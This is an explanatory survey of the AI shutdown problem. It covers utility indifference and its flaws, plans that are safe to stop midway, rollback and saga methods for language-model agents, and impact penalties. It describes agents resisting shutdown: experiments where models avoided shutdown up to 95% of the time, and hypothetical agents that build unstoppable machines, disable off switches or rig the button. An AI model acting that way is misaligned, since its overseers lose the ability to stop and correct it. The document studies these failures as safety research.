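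Since the two cases are equal, the probability of a press makes no difference, and the agent picks the first action with the highest v_N. An ordinary maximiser of U_N that was certain nobody would press the button would make the same choice.

The corrected agent doesn't have this false belief. It may predict with 99% confidence that the programmers will press the button. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) explains that he chose to alter an AI's values instead of its beliefs because "the button will never be pushed" is hard to define in basic terms, and because giving a very intelligent system a false belief could have unpredictable effects.

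*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proves a more general version for events that an agent cannot influence. If the agent's reward is the same constant whenever such an event happens, the agent behaves as if the event were impossible. Similarly, if a coin landing heads would leave a gambler with the same amount of money whatever they bet, they should accept any odds on tails, just like someone convinced that the coin can't land heads.

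*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* gives another example, set in a casino. A customer divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box they keep. Before the toss, the attendant adds money to the blue box until it matches the red one. The customer should put all $100 in the red box, because an even split would guarantee only $50. This would still be true if the coin were weighted to pick the blue box 99 times out of 100. The blue box represents everything that happens after the corrected agent is shut down.

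### The construction machinery

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and has to write the software that will control the heavy machinery. With a little extra work, it can make the machines halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button.

Suppose the project is worth 100 if the machines ignore the button and 99.99 if they obey it. If somebody presses the button and the machines keep going, U_S is -1,000,000. If they halt, U_S is 0.

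| | Machines ignore the button | Machines obey the button |
|---|---|---|
| Expected normal utility, v_N | 100 | 99.99 |
| Expected shutdown utility, v_S | −1,000,000 | 0 |
| Correction, f | 1,000,100 | 99.99 |
| Total if somebody presses the button | 100 | 99.99 |

Even if the agent is almost certain that the programmers will press the button, it builds the machines that ignore it. The correction offsets the whole loss of a million, so the agent compares only 100 with 99.99. If the programmers raised the loss to a billion, the correction would rise by the same amount.

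The general result is Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper. Take any two first actions, a and b. Action a is better by ε according to v_N, and action b is better by δ according to v_S. The proof has three steps:

1. The expected utility of any first action under U is its v_N, as shown above.
2. The expected utility of a is therefore higher than that of b by exactly ε.
3. The agent chooses a, however small ε is and however large δ is, because δ has cancelled out.

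Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online explanation of the method, traces the problem to the minus sign in the correction. Because the correction subtracts the expected shutdown utility, anything that makes a shutdown go worse increases the agent's compensation. The article warns designers never to put a negative sign in front of a utility function.

When the programmers press the button, the agent itself shuts down as they intended. It would stop the machines too if it could, since by then it is maximising U_S. But it wrote the machines' software one step earlier, when their behaviour after a press had no effect on its choice. The agent therefore meets the first requirement but not the fourth.

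Without the correction, the agent would build machines that obey the button unless it thought the chance of a press was below about one in a hundred million. But it would also expect a utility of 99.99 if nobody pressed the button and 0 if somebody did, so it would be willing to give up some utility to disable the button. Utility indifference removes the agent's reason to interfere with the button, but also its reason to make the button work on anything else.

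The theorem doesn't imply that the agent prefers unstoppable machines. It would build stoppable ones if they took slightly less effort, and it would leave working stop controls in place if removing them took any effort. The trouble is that safety then depends on which option happens to take less effort.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how fragile this is, using small games between a person and an AI system. The system has a 10% chance of starting with a sign error in its reward function, and in half of those cases the person can lose 50 units because of the error. If the system has to obey a shutdown command and can't avoid receiving one, the person gains 0.9 units on average.

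Carey then lets the system avoid the state where the button works, and gives it a simple form of utility indifference. If avoiding the button slightly lowers the system's utility, it accepts shutdown and the person can still gain 0.9. If avoiding the button slightly raises its utility, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts, the person has no strategy with a positive expected result. Carey notes that the same game could describe a system that removes the parts of itself that would carry out the shutdown. This simple form of indifference therefore also fails to preserve shutdown behaviour in subagents.

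There is some disagreement about how far Theorem 6 applies to other versions of the method. Soares and colleagues write that Armstrong's version avoids this failure, although it can make an agent take bad gambles. But Armstrong's 2015 paper still mentions the concern that the agent could create subagents without the part that lets people update its values, which a small change might resolve. In his 2010 report, he expected a self-improving AI to keep the correction when it rewrote its utility function, but warned that this was not automatically true.

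Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, build the fourth property into the definition of shutdown, so an agent has shut down only if all of its subagents have too. They also separate the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, because an agent that has created incorrigible subagents may try to obey and fail. They find that utility indifference works only under several conditions, one of which is that the agent can still obey no matter what it did earlier. The construction agent lost that ability when it wrote the software.

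Later designs try to fix this, including the causal indifference that Carey and Everitt analyse and the method in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which needs an extension to cover new agents. These designs also have to define what counts as a subagent, which is difficult.

### A device that presses the button

Utility indifference has a second fault, which involves the shutdown button directly. Suppose the agent is waiting for a coin toss that gives it a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could first build a small mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

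With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. The agent's expected normal utility, given that the button isn't pressed, is now 10. The correction makes a shutdown worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", and it breaks the third requirement.

An arm and a coin are harmless enough, but an agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after any disappointing result, so that the programmers would press the button. The commitment could be a device that keeps running without the agent.

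Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical situations might solve this problem. They are less hopeful about the construction machinery, because compensating the agent for a bad shutdown is central to how utility indifference works.

### How much should an agent pay to keep things stoppable?

The construction example also shows that the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. The agent has to choose the machines worth 100 to act exactly like a maximiser of U_N until somebody presses the button, but it has to choose the ones worth 99.99 to make sure that its creations obey shutdown commands. No correction can satisfy both requirements literally, so the agent needs a rule for how much normal utility to give up.

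Soares and colleagues raise this question without answering it, but in a footnote they warn against telling the agent to spread its shutdown behaviour "at all costs", because it might waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked. A construction agent with that instruction might test the brakes for years without building anything.

The agent can weigh the expected loss against the value of the project only after somebody decides how much normal work a clean shutdown is worth. The two rankings alone can't settle that, because the size of the loss is partly arbitrary. If the chance of a press is 1%, a loss of a million becomes an expected loss of 10,000, a hundred times what the project is worth. If the programmers divided every value of U_S by a thousand, the expected loss would fall to 10, but U_S would still rank all the ways of shutting down in the same order.

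Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" by making models perform worse. He doubts that the case for accepting this tax is as strong as its supporters think. He points out that an agent with several goals might care about human preferences as well as its own survival, so we can't assume that it will resist shutdown when continuing would cause a catastrophe.

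He also finds the experimental evidence thin. In the most comprehensive experiment he discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to comply reduced this to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown.

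These are good reasons not to assume that every capable model will resist shutdown. But Thorstad deliberately leaves the fourth property aside, and his objections do little to weaken Theorem 6. The construction agent never resists shutdown. The maths experiment measured whether a model would let itself be stopped, which is little evidence of whether it would make an effort to make other programs stoppable.

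Thorstad's point about multiple goals helps in one way. If U_N gives some weight to the safety of people near the machines, or to the operators' wish to be able to stop them, that could easily be worth more than 0.01, and the agent would write the safer software without U_S. But the programmers don't trust U_N, and they included the button in case they got U_N wrong.

### When the episode simply ends

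An episode-bounded agent can leave the same machinery behind even if it has no shutdown button. Suppose it runs the construction project for ten steps and counts no reward after the tenth. It can earn 100 by then with machines that nobody can stop, or 99.99 with machines that have a working stop command. The machines keep digging after step 10, but the terminal value is zero in both cases, so the agent chooses the machines that nobody can stop.

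In both agents, the cause is that a later state carries no weight in the choice. The correction cancels the value of that state for the indifferent agent, while the episode-bounded agent's objective never included it. Armstrong accepts that an indifferent agent will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for "a small epsilon of extra value now", and calls this a feature of the design. An episode-bounded agent treats its own next episode in much the same way, and may begin it on a building site full of machines that it can't stop.

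Soares and colleagues worry partly about an agent that deliberately builds successors without off switches so that they can go on pursuing its goal. An episode-bounded agent has no such motive for the time after its episode, but it could have one during the episode. If an operator is about to shut the agent down at step 6, and the agent's objective would still count what a helper program earned for it by step 10, the agent gains by starting a helper that ignores the shutdown.

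The episode-bounded agent is also easier to correct in principle. Increasing the penalty for a bad shutdown has no effect on the indifferent agent, because the correction offsets the increase. The episode-bounded agent receives no such offset, so a penalty of 0.02 for leaving unstoppable machines at step 10 would be enough to change its choice, although someone would still need to be able to tell which machines were unstoppable.

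The two agents differ most on unfinished work. Armstrong proves that an agent indifferent to a coming change in its goal doesn't plan around the change, even when it knows about it. If it can achieve something now or slightly more later, it waits, although by then it will have a different goal and will never do the work.

An indifferent agent would therefore take the pump apart at step 6 even if it knew that the operator would shut it down before it could reassemble the pump at step 7. An episode-bounded agent whose episode ends at step 6 has no reason to start the repair, because it will earn nothing from it. That protection depends on the agent knowing when its episode will end, and on the first half of the job earning nothing by itself. The second condition didn't hold for the baker, who collected the deposits before baking any cakes.

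## The case for plans that are safe to stop midway

An agent that takes a building's only pump apart at step 6 needs at least one more step to put it back together. If it connected a spare pump first, the job would take longer, but an operator could stop the agent at any point and the building would still have water. People who favour this remedy want the order and design of the work to provide the safety, whether or not the agent cares about what happens after it stops.

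An operator can end a job early in several ways. *Switching off* the agent means it takes no more actions. *Aborting* means running a procedure, prepared in advance, that brings the half-done job to a harmless end. *Undoing* means reversing completed actions to get back to an earlier state. *Handing over* means giving the unfinished work to a person or another program, with enough information to continue it. An abort procedure may undo some steps but doesn't have to. For example, a surgeon who has to stop an operation closes the wound without putting back anything already removed.

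### The car and the replicating machines

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the difference between switching off and aborting with the example of an AI told to paint a car pink. The AI first builds microscopic machines that copy themselves, to do the painting. If an operator then presses the shutdown button, the AI saves itself to disk and does nothing more, but the machines it has already built may go on copying themselves.

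In Yudkowsky's terms, an *abortable* plan would have given every machine, including the copies, a way to destroy itself quietly on command. The operator could give that command at any moment, and the AI would have to do very little to carry it out. What counts is the combined effect of the work done so far and the abort procedure. Write a₁, a₂, … for the steps of the plan, b_k for the abort procedure after step k, and D for the size of the lasting effect. The plan is abortable if

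D(a₁, …, a_k, b_k) is small for every step k at which somebody might stop it.

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, set a stricter condition in a list of requirements for impact measures, which are formulas for how much an agent changes the world. He wanted a measure to be "shutdown-safe", meaning that it penalises any plan that would have a large impact if somebody disabled the agent partway through. A disabled agent can't run an abort procedure, so D(a₁, …, a_k) has to be small without b_k. The painting machines with a self-destruct command would fail this condition if only the AI could send the command.

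Turner gives the example of juggling bombs. A good juggler who finishes the routine leaves everything as it was, so a measure that looks only at completed plans would rate the routine as low impact. He adds that such a plan is also more likely to go wrong if one step fails, even if nobody shuts the agent down. Turner no longer endorses his list for grading impact measures, but the juggling problem doesn't depend on the rest of the list.

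Ordinary computer maintenance can also be unsafe to stop midway. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of language-model agents that repair faulty cloud services. One sample repair shuts down every running copy of a service, patches the software and then starts three copies again. On the paper's scale of how badly the system is doing, the score rises from 15 to 22 during the repair and then falls to 11. If somebody disabled the agent at 22, users would be worse off than if the repair had never started.

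An episode-bounded agent has no reason of its own to prepare an abort procedure, because it gets no reward after it is stopped. Somebody else has to require the procedure, or build software that won't proceed without one. Even then, abortable planning does little about delayed harm from work the agent finishes, such as the wear on the pump.

### What should stopping mean for half a building?

Soares and colleagues point out that shutdown is easy to define for an agent that runs on one computer and has had little effect on the outside world. It can save itself to disk and turn off the power. They ask what an agent should do if it has started constructing a building. Abandoning the heavy machinery immediately may endanger people nearby, but dismantling everything it has started would require parts of the agent to stay active for hours or days.

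Suppose a crane is holding a steel beam over the site when the order to stop arrives. The agent could make the site safe by lowering the beam, bracing any loose wall and locking the gate, rather than stopping immediately or demolishing the building. This might take twenty minutes, and people could then decide whether to finish or demolish the building. For most projects this looks like the best choice, because the agent deals with the immediate danger without having to judge what should become of the site.

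Even so, the agent still controls a crane during the twenty minutes of clean-up after someone orders it to stop. That is reasonable if the project has run out of money, but much less so if the operator stopped the agent because it was behaving dangerously. A longer clean-up means the operator has to rely for longer on the program they were trying to switch off.

The agent can also misread its duty to clean up. Soares and colleagues warn that any shutdown policy that makes an agent dispose of dangerous materials seems open to "perverse instantiation", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a solution that follows the letter of an instruction but violates its intention. An agent told to leave no solvents on the site could pour them down a drain. One told to leave the site as it found it could knock down a new wall that was holding up the house next door.

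The conflict between stopping and cleaning up affects how researchers measure obedience. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), a language model works through a routine job on a remote computer and receives an order to halt after its first or second command. The model counts as having stopped only if it issues no further commands. This rule is sensible when the commands only check things like disk space, but on the building site, lowering the beam would count as disobedience.

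Developers can reduce the conflict by limiting what the agent can do in its last moments. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes an agent system for long tasks in which the software prompts the agent to consolidate its findings as a deadline approaches. After the deadline, the agent gets one short call, without tools, to write up a partial result. The software uses hard cancellation only as a last resort. Without tools, the agent can describe a half-finished job but can't make it worse. This suits research and writing, but an agent would still need its tools to get the beam down.

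### A party stopped after three of five steps

OpenAI's 2023 guidance, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, recommends preparing the clean-up in advance. In its example, an agent is scheduling a meeting for five people and has sent two invitations when someone switches it off. The agent could already have set up a script to tell those two people that it has stopped and that the meeting may not happen. Such a script is simple enough to run without any part of the agent staying active.

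Larger jobs leave more choices. Suppose an agent is arranging a retirement party for 40 people in five steps:

1. Reserve a hall for $800, of which $100 is non-refundable.
2. Email the invitations.
3. Order food for $1,200, with a cancellation fee of $200.
4. Hire a bus for $500 to bring the guests from the station.
5. Send the guests the timetable.

An operator stops the agent after step 3. By then, six guests have bought $50 train tickets that they can't return.

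| Response | Cost to the organisers | Result for the guests |
|---|---|---|
| Stop dead | $2,000 | They reach the station and find no bus |
| Cancel what the agent did | $300 | There is no party, and six of them lose $50 each |
| Hand over to a colleague | $2,500 and two hours' work | The party goes ahead |

Stopping without cancelling or handing over is the worst response here, because the organisers pay for a hall and food that the guests may never reach. The choice between cancelling and handing over depends on why the operator stopped the agent. If the guest of honour has fallen ill, cancelling makes sense. If the operator needed the computer, a colleague can hire the bus and send the timetable. If the agent had started inviting strangers, the colleague shouldn't rely on the agent's own account and would need a record of its actions that it couldn't edit.

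Undoing an agent's actions may not settle its commitments to other people, as the example of the six train tickets shows. Cancelling puts the organisers nearly back where they started, but not the guests who have bought tickets or turned down other invitations. The baker who closes on Friday could return every deposit, and the families would still have no time to find another cake for Saturday. If the baker had told them a month earlier, the refund would have been enough. An abort procedure should therefore start by telling the people who are relying on the work, which usually takes little effort and helps even when nobody can reverse anything.

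The agent could also have put its steps in a better order. If it had booked the hall, the food and the bus before inviting anyone, a stop after three steps would have left three bookings to cancel and no disappointed guests. But it would have had to order the food without knowing how many people were coming. Plans that are safe to stop often have a drawback like this, and somebody has to decide whether it is worth accepting.

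### Atomic commits, sagas and leases

Database engineers have worked on the problem of half-finished jobs for decades. Their strictest method is the *atomic commit*, in which either every change takes effect or none does. In a common two-phase version, a coordinating program has each system prepare its change and report whether it can complete it. If they all can, the coordinator signals them to proceed. Otherwise, they all discard their changes. The hall, the caterer and the bus company would each hold a place for the party until all three had agreed.

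Holding places causes problems when a job takes a long time. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, explain that long transactions can slow a system down severely or set off a chain of rollbacks. The usual alternative is the *saga*, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987. A saga divides a long job into short transactions and pairs each with a *compensating transaction* that reverses its effects, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". If the fourth step fails, the software compensates for the third, then the second, then the first.

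Compensation is looser than reversal. *POLAR* (2026) explains that in classical planning theory, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. Reserving the hall is irreversible by that definition, because the organisers never get the $100 back. In a saga, the reservation would still count as an action the software can compensate for.

A saga also needs a working program to run the compensations. A *lease* avoids this requirement because it is a right that expires unless its holder renews it. Suppose the hall holds a date for 24 hours at a time and the agent renews the hold every morning. If somebody switches the agent off, the date becomes available again the next day without anyone cancelling. If the painting machines needed fresh permission from the AI every minute, they would stop soon after the AI did, even if nobody sent the self-destruct command.

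Leases can also stop things that should continue. A broken network connection prevents renewal just as a deliberate shutdown does, so a lease would be a poor way to control a hospital ventilator. Letting a lease expire also doesn't cancel plans that people have already made, such as a guest's plans for Saturday.

### Rollback in language-model agents

Since 2025, several groups have applied these methods to agents built on language models. Chen and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that undoing an agent's actions helps. Their repair agent runs commands in batches of at most 20. If a batch leaves the cloud service in a worse state, a separate undo program reverses the commands in order. The system rejects any action that can't be undone or replaces it with one that can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

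With OpenAI's GPT-4o model, the system solved 9 of 13 repair problems when it could undo a failed attempt before trying again. It solved 3 when it could retry without undoing the last attempt's changes, and 2 when it had only one attempt. Most of the benefit of retrying therefore came from starting clean, although 13 problems is a small sample. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult in practice, particularly when an action affects things outside the cloud platform.

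Perera and colleagues built an add-on for existing agents that logs every action. When an action fails, the add-on retries it, then looks for an alternative and, if neither works, compensates for the earlier actions in reverse order. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the add-on succeeded in two of three runs, while ordinary agents failed all three, even with written instructions on how to recover. With the more powerful GPT-5.4, every system failed every run, including the add-on. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but they show that a stronger model didn't guarantee a clean cancellation.

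Perera and colleagues also tested *SagaLLM* (2025), which plans a job and its compensations in advance. It stores the inputs, outputs and context of each step so that compensation can still work when the original agent is no longer available, which would help an operator who has just switched the agent off. *SagaLLM* cancelled the two flights in one of three runs. In another test, the machines in a scheduling job broke down permanently. With no limit on its planning, *SagaLLM* kept making new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. Perera and colleagues had to repair the published code to run it, so the original might have done better, but an abort procedure still needs its own stopping rule.

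The timing of an interruption matters a great deal. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) caused a fault before, during or after a change to an outside system, and measured how often agents still finished the job correctly. They counted only jobs that the same agent could complete when nothing went wrong. These are the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on four computing tasks, such as updating a database or deploying a cloud service:

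| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault midway | Fault after the change, before confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Try again with a label that identifies repeat requests | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check what happened, then try again | 77% | 26% | 75% |

All the midway recoveries happened in the cloud task, where the agent could look up which parts of the deployment already existed and continue from there. In another task, the interrupted program left a lock file that blocked every later attempt. Sah and colleagues conclude that seeing the state of a half-finished job isn't enough if the agent has no permitted way to repair it. They studied faults rather than deliberate stops, but an operator who stops an agent midway could face similar problems.

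If the change has gone through but the confirmation is lost, trying again can charge a customer twice. The labels prevent this only if the receiving system checks them. Across all 12 test tasks, labels alone gave a recovery rate of 33%, which rose to 97% when Sah and colleagues made every receiving system recognise repeats. For this kind of fault, the design of the receiving systems mattered far more than what the agent did.

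Interruptions by users are also difficult for agents. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents on long web tasks that make lasting changes, and found that powerful models still struggled to handle new instructions partway through. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### Who has permission to clean up?

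*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* advises that users always be able to stop an agent gracefully, completely or for one kind of action, for instance by revoking its access to financial credentials. But the agent may need those credentials to cancel a food order and collect the refund. An operator who revokes all access at once could prevent the agent from carrying out its abort procedure.

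*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes attaching an explicit compensation to every action with outside effects, so that permission to act includes permission to reverse the action later. It acknowledges that this is hard when several agents work at once. For example, if one agent cancels a hall booking after another has printed the address on posters, someone has to deal with the posters too. *Always-On Agents* found no work that tested whether an agent's outside actions could be reversed once its authority had lapsed. Operators could give the right to cancel to a separate program or a person, so that reversal doesn't depend on the agent.

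OpenAI acknowledges in its guidance that fallback procedures become harder to maintain as jobs grow more complicated. Some procedures might need a second AI agent to carry them out, and the operator would have to be able to stop that agent too. OpenAI also notes that stopping a faulty agent can do more harm than good if it is helping in a life-threatening emergency.

### Actions that nobody can undo

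*Always-On Agents* explains that an agent often can't literally undo its outside effects because it doesn't own them. The sender of an email can't make someone forget it after reading it. A deleted file is gone if there is no copy, and money transferred may be lost if the recipient won't return it. Most physical changes, such as felling a tree, are also permanent. A refund or an apology may reduce the harm, but it doesn't restore the earlier state.

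The best available precaution is to leave actions that can't be undone until last. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether software can reverse or delay them. When its agent books a trip, it reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately because it can cancel them. The software holds the confirmation email until the rest of the job is ready to become final. If the flight booking fails, the software cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

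The researchers ran 500 trials in which a job failed or lost its approval, so its email should not have gone out. Without protection, all 500 emails went out. A saga let 400 through, and restarting from saved checkpoints let 200 through. *Atomix* let none through, and neither did two older methods that the researchers had set up specifically for email. In 500 matching trials where the email should have gone out, every method delivered it every time.

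Holding back emails is a different problem from recovering after errors. When faults affected 30% of the agent's actions, *Atomix* cleanly completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks, only one more than restarting from checkpoints. Most other methods completed at most two.

Somebody also has to label the irreversible actions correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the email, 300 of the 500 went out. If Perera and colleagues' add-on can't find a compensation for an unlabelled action, it assumes that the action has no side effects. This is risky, and they acknowledge that it is a simplification. Refusing the action, as the cloud-repair system does, is safer, but it would stop a party planner from ever sending an invitation.

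A simpler version of this precaution lets a person check a change before it becomes final. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) describes a business where an agent might overwrite good records and affect payouts. A second agent now collects new records in a temporary store and notifies an employee, who can undo a mistake.

Waiting doesn't help when a job needs two irreversible actions. If an agent has to transfer a deposit and email a signed contract, one will go first, and the other may fail. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that no software between the agent and its tools can prevent this, because the bank and the email server would themselves have to support an all-or-nothing commit. Even a plan with a single irreversible action can't be fully aborted once the agent has taken it. An operator who stops the party-planning agent after the invitations go out has to put somebody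 else in charge or write to 40 people.

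## The case for charging the agent for the state it leaves

Designers can replace the terminal value of zero with a penalty, so that the agent loses reward for leaving the world in a worse condition, although it still counts nothing that happens after its episode ends. A party-planning agent that lost reward for every stranded guest would have a reason to book the bus before sending the invitations, even if nobody had told it what order to work in.

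Operations researchers have long used terminal costs for this purpose, but someone has to know what each final state is worth. Designers use an *impact penalty* to try to avoid most of the work of valuing states. They define one general measure of how far the agent has changed the world and subtract a proportional amount from the agent's reward. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who helped develop several such measures, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that human values are hard to specify in full, but it may be easier to specify that an agent should have little impact.

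### One bill at the end, or one at every step

With a single charge at the end of the episode, the objective becomes

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T − w · d(s_T, b)]

Here b is the *baseline*, the state against which the designer measures change. d is the distance between the final state and the baseline, and the weight w converts that distance into lost reward.

For the pump, the baseline can be a pump with no wear, and the distance from it can be the units of wear at step 10. If the penalty is w per unit of wear, always skipping maintenance returns 15 − 10w and always maintaining returns 10, so the agent switches to maintaining when w exceeds 0.5. The designer can set w above 0.5 without knowing the later repair bill.

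Many researchers charge the agent at every step instead. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a weighted distance from each step's reward. The pump agent would then be charged ten times for wear from step 1 but only once for wear from step 10. With a weight of 0.12, it would maintain the pump for six steps and skip the last four, because a skip at step 7 earns 0.5 and incurs only 0.48 in charges. A single final charge of 0.12 would not deter any of the skips. Charging at every step therefore penalizes early damage heavily but still leaves a small end effect.

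A third arrangement charges the agent only for the change in distance since the previous step, and refunds it when the distance falls. Without discounting, the charges add up like this:

(d₁ − d₀) + (d₂ − d₁) + … + (d_T − d_{T−1}) = d_T − d₀

If the agent starts at the baseline, d₀ is zero and only the final distance remains. *All's Well That Ends Well* (2022) proves that the size of this kind of penalty depends only on the agent's final impact, and Naiff and Goel's *Low-impact agency* (2023) gives the version with a discount factor. The agent learns the penalty for each action immediately, but its total penalty is the same as if it were penalized once at the end. It also incurs no net penalty for taking the pump apart at step 6 if it reassembles the pump by step 10, so it still needs a plan that is safe to stop midway.

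A strict ban on irreversible change would stop an agent from doing tasks that require it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs, whereas an agent can cross a room without breaking a vase. A ban would forbid breaking either the eggs or the vase. With a suitable weight, a penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for making the omelette.

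### Change compared with what?

The obvious baseline for a pump is the same pump without wear. A baseline is less obvious for most of the world, because it changes by itself while an agent works. The simplest choice is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began.

Suppose a robot has to cross a restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying a dish of sushi to a customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, a dish is missing compared with the starting state, so the robot is penalised. It can avoid the penalty by knocking the sushi off the belt before the customer gets it. This is *interference*, in which the agent stops something that other people or natural processes would have done anyway. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, point out that a starting-state baseline can even penalise the moving hands of a clock.

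The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the robot receives no penalty for the missing dish.

This baseline fails in a different case. A vase is about to fall off the end of a belt and break, and the robot earns a reward for lifting it off. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a change. Suppose the rescue earns 5 and each step with an intact vase incurs a penalty of 1. With twelve steps remaining, the robot ends with −7 if it keeps the vase safe, but 4 if it puts the vase back on the belt after one step. This is *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own earlier effects, here including the benefit it was supposed to provide. A single final charge doesn't help, since the robot could still avoid it by letting the vase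 break before the end.

Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing for that step, starting from the agent's current state. The robot incurs one penalty for lifting the vase. On the next step, the vase would stay safe if the robot did nothing, so putting it back doesn't reduce the penalty.

| Baseline | A customer eats the sushi | The robot rescues the vase |
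|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The robot pays, so it removes the sushi | No charge |
| Inaction | No charge | The robot pays while the vase is intact, so it puts the vase back |
| Stepwise inaction | No charge | The robot pays once and leaves the vase alone |

The stepwise baseline requires a penalty at every step, so a designer who wants to penalize the agent only once, for the final state, has to choose one of the other two baselines.

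Both inaction baselines also rest on the assumption that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so the stepwise baseline doesn't penalize it for spilling coffee on the seats. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) add that the ordinary inaction baseline has the same fault when an agent takes over a moving car from a human driver. Experts could write a safe default policy for each such task, but this takes time and isn't always possible.

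### How much has changed?

The next choice is the distance measure. A simple one, *unreachability*, is high when the agent can't get back to the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so once an agent has broken one of a hundred vases, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking the rest.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* to correct this. In its simplest form, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from state s to state x and 0 if it can't. The distance between the current state s and the baseline s′ is the average, over every possible state x, of

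max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The agent's penalty is the share of possible states that it could have reached from the baseline but can't reach now. A more sensitive version gives partial credit for states that the agent can still reach slowly, so it also penalizes damage that takes time to repair.

Suppose a room has two vases and no glue. The room has four possible states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. From the first state, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach two of the four, so the distance is 0.5. After it breaks both, it can no longer reach three, so the distance is 0.75. Unreachability would be 1 in either case.

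The improvement shrinks as the damage grows. With k broken vases, the same calculation gives a distance of 1 − 2^(−k), so the tenth vase adds less than 0.001 to the charge. An agent that had already broken nine vases would have almost no reason to avoid breaking a tenth, unless someone gave some states more weight than others.

*Attainable utility preservation*, the method of Turner and colleagues, measures change through goals instead of states. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are other goals the agent might have been given. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most the agent could expect to earn on goal i if it takes action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The charge for an action is

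λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

where λ is the weight and each sum runs over all the auxiliary goals.

Suppose the goals for a pump room are a full tank, a quiet room and a dry floor. If the agent does nothing, it could earn 10, 6 and 4 on these goals, for a total of 20. If it takes the pump apart, it could earn 4, 9 and 4. The sizes of the changes add up to 9. Dividing 9 by 20 and multiplying by a weight of 0.67 gives a charge of about 0.30.

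Turner and colleagues' measure penalizes the agent for gains as well as losses, so making the room quieter counts against it just as making the tank harder to fill does. An agent that is off can't pursue any goal, so disabling its off switch makes it better able to pursue almost every goal. A measure that penalized only losses would miss this.

### Tests in small simulated rooms

Researchers first tested these choices in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of a few squares. Gridworlds are far simpler than anything an agent encounters in real use, but they make it easy to see which incentive each choice creates.

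Turner and colleagues built or borrowed five test environments, each with a different possible side effect: the agent could push a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it, bump into a pacing person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone. Completing the task earned 1 point, and a hidden score subtracted 2 for the side effect. The researchers generated the auxiliary goals at random, using 30 by default. The table shows which agents achieved the best available outcome.

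| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
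| Attainable utility, charging losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Most of the differences come from the baseline and from whether the agent is penalized for gains. Turner and colleagues therefore expect relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains.

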